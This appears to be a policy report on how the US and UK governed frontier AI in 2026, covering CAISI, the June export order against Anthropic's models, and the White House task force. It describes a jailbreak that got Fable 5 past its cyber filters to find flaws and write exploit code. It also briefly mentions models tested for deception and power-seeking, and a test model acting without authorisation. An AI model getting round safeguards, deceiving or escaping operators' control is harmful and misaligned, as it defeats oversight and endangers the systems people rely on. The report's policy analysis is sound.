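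### Proposals to strengthen it

The most modest proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026. It would write the centre into law, rename it again and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. House rules barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

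The $20 million is only a third more than CAISI had in 2026 with the loan, so the bill would mainly provide stability. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and could help it recruit. A president could still replace the director or withhold reports unless Congress wrote protections against this into the statute.

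Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also drafted the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, take the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice, so CAISI would have almost no authority over the models themselves. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats objected to how broadly it would do so.

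*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, makes a bigger proposal, for a centre called "CAISI+". The centre would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Much of the set-up cost would go on a secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which foreign spies would have good reason to steal. The facility's computing cluster could be small, with between 128 and 512 advanced chips, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

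The memo deals with loss of control more directly than the two bills do. CAISI+ would test models for deception and power-seeking (attempts to gain resources or influence that nobody asked for). Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. But the memo only recommends that the White House study whether the centre needs stronger powers, such as access to models or the right to demand evidence after an incident. Even with all the proposed new channels, an official could warn the president within an hour but still lack the power to stop the model.

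| Proposal | Mandate | Money | Authority over developers | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Present tasks, written into law | $20 million a year | None, but a study of new powers | NIST, with a study of moving |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Present tasks, plus licensing auditors | $100 million a year | Developers must hire a licensed auditor | Commerce, outside NIST |
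| CAISI+ | Large-scale risks, including deceptive models, and emergency warnings | $67 million to $155 million a year, plus set-up | None at first, but a study of new powers | Commerce, with a direct line to the president |

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding faults in a profitable product. Wilson's findings about core missions suggest they are right to take this seriously. Energy has secure laboratories and powerful computers, and State has experience negotiating with other governments. Defense has expertise in military use, but it also buys models and has punished a supplier for restricting one, so it would be a poor place for an impartial tester. Any move could also drive away staff, of whom CAISI has too few to lose many, and weaken the trust that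 companies have in NIST, which has never been their regulator. A move that brought no new powers would probably not be worth the disruption.

### Congress after the midterms

Congress had not passed any of these plans by early December 2026. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte still hoped that before the new Congress met on 3 January he could pass his summer bill, which included $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers, so many of them had little reason to accept his terms in the old Congress's final weeks.

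Obernolte and Trahan also increasingly disagreed over the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that he had introduced in June. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without him. Obernolte's bill would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This emergency power would be the strongest remedy, since it covers models still inside the developer's own systems. The secretary would hold it but would need someone able to recognise an imminent catastrophe, and CAISI is the obvious candidate within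 the department.

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the main testing job to the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, which could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, unless the government missed its deadline. The reviews would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Commerce would write the regulations.

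Meanwhile, a bill of 22 October would give NIST more voluntary work. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would work with industry to develop standards for protecting models from foreign exploitation and for using AI in cyber defence. If Congress passed both bills, NIST would get more advisory tasks, while the NSA would get the right to see the models. This would fit the prediction that a new AI body gets a mandate to study and advise but not the power to stop a model. However, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process that NIST would lead.

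### Answers to the five questions, December 2026

1. **Who must watch the risk?** CAISI has a continuing task to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it comes from the commerce secretary and a successor could withdraw it. Its staff can study loss of control, though nothing in their published task list requires them to.

2. **Who has a right to the facts?** CAISI depends on agreements that developers sign voluntarily. It needs no permission to test models whose weights are public.

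3. **Who may stop or change a model?** CAISI cannot. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary do so, and CAISI could then supply the evidence.

4. **Who has the staff and the money?** CAISI has very good experts but few of them, and part of its money in 2026 was a temporary loan. It has not had a permanent director since July.

5. **Who answers for failure?** On paper, the acting director answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president and can face questions from Congress. The informal line to the White House makes it harder to say who should explain a warning that nobody acted on.

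## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

CAISI cannot stop a model, but another part of the Commerce Department did so in June 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of sensitive technology. On 12 June it told Anthropic that no foreign national could access two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

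### Before the order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that wanted to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra filters to block requests that could help with a cyberattack.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills, but Anthropic had warned that somebody would probably find one eventually.

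Relations with the government were already poor because of the Pentagon dispute. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. By this account, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

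### From the warning to the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

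The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

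Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, ending the order after 18 days. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

| Official | Office | Reported part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Signed the order, the partial release and the withdrawal | His letters |
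| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Took Amazon's warning and argued with Anthropic's chief executive | Unnamed sources |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Attended an emergency meeting and joined the calls | Unnamed sources |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Attended the emergency meeting | Unnamed sources |
| David Sacks | Adviser to Trump, formerly his AI czar | Defended the order | His public posts |
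| Jeffrey Kessler | Head of BIS | Defended the order to Congress in July | His testimony |

The emergency meeting comes from a Politico report that Digital Today summarised. Lutnick is the only official with a documented part in the reversal.

### Why the government acted

The jailbreak was the main reason officials gave reporters for the order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an administration official also said Mythos had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were stronger. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a third concern, that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

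These reasons implied different conditions for ending the order. Anthropic could block a jailbreak with a better filter or drop a suspect customer, but it could do nothing about the security of government networks.

Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's statement on 12 June had mentioned the flaws but not the exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

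Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. She said defenders need to ask a model exactly these questions. Sacks considered the jailbreak much more serious, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If Anthropic's tests were sound, removing Fable did little to keep this particular ability from attackers, because they could have used another model.

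### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had mostly used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the two provisions it cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick nonetheless applied the order to foreign nationals from every country, and did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind.

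The order also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. This rule covers a foreign engineer who opens a file of model weights. It is much less clear that the rule covers a customer who only reads the model's answers, because the customer never sees the weights or the code.

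BIS's own rules make this harder for the government. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The rules on deemed exports also exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. That exemption weakens one reply Commerce could make, which is that customers can copy a model by distillation (asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers).

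In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible. He suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build hacking tools. But he wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public, and Lutnick's order named the models rather than any kind of answer. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Another company sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order.

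### The terms of release

Mythos, the less protected model, came back before Fable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, which he listed in an annex. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the technology, since they knew every organisation on the list but could not know who Fable's users were.

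To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to press accounts in mid-June, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. The government therefore seems to have settled for less than it first wanted.

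Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, let officials test the safeguards as well as the models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. According to DW, Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited the company's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them. The promises cover only Anthropic, and the public documents set no penalty for breaking them, although Lutnick could presumably respond with another order.

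### The executive order and CAISI's tests

Trump had signed his order on frontier models ten days before Lutnick's letter. The test and framework it called for were not due until August, so no threshold yet existed for Fable in June. Anthropic had already given the government time with the model before release, which is roughly what the framework would later call for. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic told reporters that officials had explicitly approved Fable's release. An administration official complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A formal process would have left a written decision that both sides could consult.

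Lutnick acted under a separate statute, so he did not violate Trump's order, but he imposed the kind of licence requirement that the order's drafters had avoided. His department also had only a minor, consultative role in the framework.

Kessler defended the decision at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that it was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's function. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two statements are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but only CAISI's own findings could show how much they supported the order. The speed of events suggests that Amazon's report influenced the decision on 12 June more than CAISI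 did. CAISI probably mattered more later, when Commerce needed someone to check the repair.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government got a similar result from OpenAI without a licence requirement. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the White House asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but complied. It released GPT-5.6 to a short list of approved partners on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick let Mythos 5 return. The government thus delayed wider access and approved the first users without publishing a test for either decision.

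Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The case of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials meant to apply this rough rule to more than one company. But the rule used a rival's product as the measure, so OpenAI could not have worked out from it which score on which test would let a model go straight to the public.

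OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. But early cooperation had not protected Anthropic.

### How far the power reaches

There is a good case that the government already has the authority it needs. It took two of the world's most capable models off the market within five hours of sending a letter, without a new law or a court order. A regulator with a law written for this purpose might not have acted faster.

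But the order worked so completely because Anthropic could not identify its foreign users. A company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. Export rules also exempt widely available software, which probably includes models whose weights anyone can download. The rules might not stop a developer's American staff from running a dangerous model inside the company, where loss of control might begin. Export controls are therefore strongest against foreign misuse of a model that a law-abiding American company keeps on its own servers.

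How officials used the power is a separate problem. Lutnick signed the letter, but Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos, and the NSA had reportedly wanted controls for other reasons. The administration also had a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that its willingness to withdraw the best models so abruptly showed that the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

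There was no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic and several partners started to write one. Their draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker must do, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The draft might be sensible, but it would be odd for the companies under scrutiny to decide alone when the government should step in.

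On balance, the case shows that the government can stop some models, but not that anyone has the job of deciding when it should.

### What the theories got right

The order closely fits the prediction that leaders pressure companies before accepting new duties. Lutnick acted about a day after Amazon's warning. Five weeks later Kessler expected more rules on model releases, but told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Scharpf's work on vetoes helps explain why Lutnick could act so quickly. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter did not need their formal approval.

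Amazon's role supports the prediction that a second examiner needs its own access to the facts. Its researchers tested the model themselves and reported something that had not prompted a decision during months of official contact with Anthropic. However, Amazon is not a public body, and nobody had assigned its researchers the task.

Weaver's theory of blame explains the order less well. It implies that a cautious minister would commission a study, but Lutnick signed an order that angered customers and allies before anyone had reported a harmful attack. Amazon's warning may have changed his calculation, because he and Bessent would have had to explain why they ignored the warning if an attack had followed. If so, a private warning from a well-known executive can be almost as effective as a public disaster, but only for dangers that somebody powerful chooses to report.

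The NSA's reported lobbying fits the prediction that agencies pursue the parts of AI risk closest to their existing work. Even so, it wanted another department to impose the controls, which is a way to gain influence without taking responsibility. None of the reasons officials gave concerned loss of control.

### Answers to the five questions, July 2026

1. **Who must watch the risk?** BIS must watch exports, not frontier models as such. In this case the warning came from a company, and the task of assessing models belonged to CAISI.

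2. **Who has a right to the facts?** BIS can ask questions when a company applies for a licence, which is after it has decided that the company needs one. Anthropic's promises to share more are voluntary and do not bind its competitors.

3. **Who may stop or change a model?** The commerce secretary can restrict foreign access at once, and this may force a company to withdraw the model altogether. He cannot clearly order a repair or stop purely American use, and no court had settled whether ordinary access to a model counts as an export.

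4. **Who has the staff and the money?** BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but that money would have to cover chips and much else. It relied on CAISI's small staff for technical judgement.

5. **Who answers for failure?** Lutnick signed the letters, and Kessler had to defend them to Congress. But members had to raise the matter at a budget hearing, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Nobody had a duty to publish the reasons for the order, or to explain a decision to leave some other model alone.

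## The White House task force and the committees of Congress

By the end of summer 2026, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the NSA and several White House aides had taken part in decisions about frontier models. In the autumn President Trump tried to bring this work under one group, the Super Intelligence Force. He created it in a social media post rather than by statute or executive order, so it had no legal powers of its own. A month later Democrats won both chambers of Congress and began to disagree about whether Congress should also have a single committee for AI.

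### A new name and a voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump hosted a White House lunch for nearly two dozen technology leaders, then signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications wherever the law allows, but it gave officials no new power over developers. ExecutiveGov says the order set up the Super Intelligence Force, but the full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not mention a task force.

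The new name makes loss of control harder to discuss. For now, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers even software that recommends films. In Alex Sobel's British bill, by contrast, "superintelligence" means only AI that can defeat human authority. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. A future law on super intelligence would cover only the systems that fit that definition.

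The same day, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Amazon, whose researchers set off the June order against Anthropic, is not listed as a signatory. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised its compliance and then skipped the outside reviews would risk a lawsuit.

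### Who has a seat

Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The four report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

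Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays a longer list of members from the Wall Street Journal. It includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The list includes nobody from the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security departments, but it is incomplete, so one of them may be represented. The task force is also supposed to coordinate with Homeland Security, among other agencies. But a coordinator would normally want all three departments represented, because CAISI and many of the government's other technical experts work in them.

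The task force's first purpose, according to Trump's announcement, is to keep America leading the world in AI. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. He may be right if the likely alternative is a less careful rival, but a group with this purpose would find it hard to recommend a delay. In September, before his appointment, Clayton rejected calls to pause AI development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

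### What it can order

The task force can only study, coordinate and recommend. According to officials the Journal cited, it will leave the companies mainly responsible for managing risk. Its leaders can do more only through the offices they already run. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how they divided the work at their first meeting on 15 October.

| Task | Leader | What the leader's own office can do |
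|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the accord | Clayton, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Coordinate the intelligence agencies |
| Incident reporting and response | Michael | Direct Pentagon research |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | Manage federal hiring rules |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | Investigate and sue companies |
| Study of AI risks | Sacks | Advise the president |

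Ferguson has the most useful powers for dealing with developers. Besides suing companies, his commission can order them to answer questions about their practices, as it did with makers of companion chatbots in September 2025. It could probably learn a lot about safety testing that way. But its job is to protect consumers and competition, and a model that tries to escape its operators' control inside a laboratory may not have harmed either.

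Reports on the charter mention no staff or budget, while even the financial stability council has some money of its own. Kupor's personnel office might help by making it easier for CAISI and other agencies to recruit engineers.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump, or until about 12 February 2027 if the period runs from its first meeting. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The White House can extend the work or transfer it to an agency after the 120 days.

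### The first two months

At their October meeting, the members adopted the charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, to assess AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The third area was a surprise. It probably includes loss of control, which Trump's June order had left out. But the request is only for a study, and both the task force and the council are advisory bodies. In September, Sacks had told AI leaders who wanted to slow down that they didn't need anyone else's permission. If he still thinks so, his council may see little for the government to do.

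The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force's four leaders had already warned all developers, after Anthropic's test model filled in visa forms, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

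Two days after the meeting, Clayton said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". He had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and prevent a repeat, and he said the case was one reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Anthropic had no obvious legal duty to follow his instructions, but it had good reason to, having lost two models for 18 days in June. Clayton also insisted that developers are responsible when their products hack a website, even if no person told the model to. His position is clearer than any in the June order. He left enforcement to the FTC and the Justice Department.

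On 12 November the members met again, and Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. According to CNA, they also discussed how to get banks, power companies and other critical operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. A 2015 law gives companies some protection when they monitor their networks and share information about threats, but it was due to expire in December. The task force could recommend renewing the law, but only Congress could renew it.

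So far, this fits the prediction that leaders reorganise offices and put pressure on companies before accepting new duties themselves, but Congress could still prove it wrong by autumn 2027.

### The Justice Department's own task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a second task force in a memorandum of 13 October, which his department made public on 5 November. Two of his deputies run it, and the FBI and several divisions of the department send representatives. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases, recommends which crimes to pursue first, advises on legislation and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

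If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect this to slow investigations, though prosecutors do not appear to need the task force's approval. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memorandum, the process should not delay cases and prosecutors can skip it in an emergency.

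Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network in Ohio. Its developer would tell Michael's committee, which might alert Ferguson's committee on law enforcement. The Justice Department, a member of that committee, would pass the case to its own task force, which would check whether another office was already investigating. A prosecutor in Ohio would be sure of having the case only after that check. The check would save time if two offices were about to interview the same engineers, but otherwise it would mostly add a step.

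The new body adds some capacity, but most of it already existed. It took over the staff and open cases of an AI task force that the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, had announced in January, mainly to challenge state AI laws in court. The new body's founding memorandum is about people who misuse AI, but Stephen Weiss, one of its leaders, also wants to press companies to keep safeguards over how their systems behave. Unlike Clayton's group, it works directly with people who can take a company to court. A case against a developer over something its model did unprompted would show that the new body had added more than a layer of bureaucracy.

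### Who in Congress gets AI?

Congress also divides responsibility for catastrophic AI risk among its committees, each of which oversees certain departments and writes laws on certain topics. A committee's chair sets its agenda, usually controls subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) and decides which bills get a vote. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that no Democrat officially becomes a House chair until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Several prospective chairs had already said what they would investigate.

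In September two Democratic senators asked for a select committee, which a chamber creates for one subject alongside its permanent committees. Ruben Gallego wrote on 9 September, and Ben Ray Luján followed on 24 September. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" because it affects national security, biotechnology, energy, finance and employment. He thought informal working groups had taught members about AI but could not build up expertise or provide years of oversight. He wanted the new committee to "complement, not displace" the existing ones (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

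According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select AI panel to protect their jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who was set to become Speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule one out. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen favoured a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

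The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping AI under their committees, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. They can also reasonably argue that the permanent committees already know the departments that would carry out an AI law and have the staff to write it. Zoe Lofgren, who expects to lead the House Science Committee, has named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Her committee is already familiar with CAISI, while a new one would need time to learn about it.

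Select committees have also had mixed results. In 2007 the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, created one on climate change over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The new panel could hold hearings but not write bills, and the major climate bill of 2009 came from Energy and Commerce. The Senate's select committee on intelligence, created in 1976 after scandals at the CIA and the FBI, has been more successful as a lasting overseer because it can write legislation for the agencies it watches. Existing chairs would be most reluctant to share that kind of power.

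Divided jurisdiction was already causing disputes in late November. Three House committees had planned to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether advanced chips had reached China illegally. Republican leaders then dropped the Intelligence Committee from the hearing and said it would hold a separate session on classified matters. Its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, objected that the committee's regular briefings made it especially well placed to question Huang (International Business Times, *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026). One of the two remaining committees was the select committee on competition with China, so creating another select committee would not necessarily end such disputes.

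House Democrats have a less formal way to agree. Their commission on AI, which Jeffries set up in December 2025, includes Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce. Critics quoted in Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* distrust the commission because its members have received large contributions from people and groups linked to the industry. The commission also cannot question an official under oath, because it belongs to one party.

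### Coordinator or agency

The best argument for a coordinator close to the president is speed. Clayton's group was at work within two weeks of its announcement, while the lawmakers who want a stronger CAISI have been trying to pass a bill since the summer. Unlike any agency head, Trump can also settle a dispute between the Pentagon and the Treasury, because he is, in Scharpf's terms, above the negotiators and can impose a decision.

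Much depends on whether he wants to. This president or the next could also close the task force with another post. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said the administration had resisted serious safeguards without offering an alternative (MeriTalk).

Clayton's preferred model is financial regulation, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed ways to assess risk in dialogue with industry. But those regulators can also inspect and punish firms, which is partly why firms take their questions seriously. Dialogue may work well for writing technical rules for AI, but it is a poor way to find out what companies don't want to discuss.

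An agency created by statute could have inspectors, a budget and a duty that continues when the president changes. But it would take time to build, and Congress might give it rules designed for older AI models. Its leaders might also have to answer to too many congressional committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

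Clayton's main job, director of national intelligence, is a possible model for a compromise. Congress created the post in 2004 because agencies had failed to share what they knew before the September 11 attacks. The director cannot run the CIA or the NSA day to day, but he has his own staff, a large say over the agencies' budgets and a legal duty to keep Congress informed. An AI coordinator set up the same way would be much stronger than the Super Intelligence Force.

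Like other forms of coordination, the White House task force would do little about loss of control, because no agency has clear power over developers in that area. A statute giving one agency that power would do more good, even if it took another year to pass.

### Answers to the five questions, December 2026

1. **Who must watch the risk?** The force must study AI risks, including "model control", until about February 2027. Nobody has to continue watching after that unless Trump extends the work or gives it to an agency.

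2. **Who has a right to the facts?** The force can ask developers to report incidents but has no legal right to an answer. The FTC and the Justice Department can compel evidence within their own fields, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas.

3. **Who may stop or change a model?** The force cannot. Its members could ask Trump to use an existing power, such as the export controls of June, or take a company to court for breaking the law.

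4. **Who has the staff and the money?** The force has senior officials with other full-time jobs and no announced budget. The Justice task force has prosecutors and investigators to draw on, but few specialists in how models behave.

5. **Who answers for failure?** Clayton reports to Trump and Wiles, and Congress can question him about AI because he already holds a post that Congress created. Its committees had not agreed which of them should do so.

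## British regulation by sector and the central AI risk function

Since 2023 Britain has had a team of civil servants, the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF), whose job is to look for AI risks that nobody else in government is handling. Washington has no such team. CAIRF keeps a register of these risks, which includes loss of control, and tries to find a department to take charge of each one. Ministers do not appear to have published the register, and in July 2026 a new prime minister abolished the ministry that housed the team.

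### Five principles for fourteen bodies

CAIRF is part of a wider plan to regulate AI by sector. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government issued a white paper (a formal statement of planned policy) that proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The medicines regulator would oversee AI that reads scans, and the financial regulators would oversee AI that approves loans. The government planned no separate AI regulator and, at first, no new law.

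The white paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision. After a 12-week consultation, ministers confirmed the approach in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in 2023. DSIT asked 13 regulators and the government's product safety office to publish plans by 30 April 2024, including an account of whether they had the right skills.

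Many consultation respondents saw benefits in a legal duty on regulators to follow the principles. Ministers chose not to impose one for now because they wanted to be able to adapt the scheme quickly.

They also recognised that some risks might not be covered by any regulator. The white paper had therefore proposed a central function inside government to monitor AI risks across the economy, help regulators work together and look for gaps in their powers.

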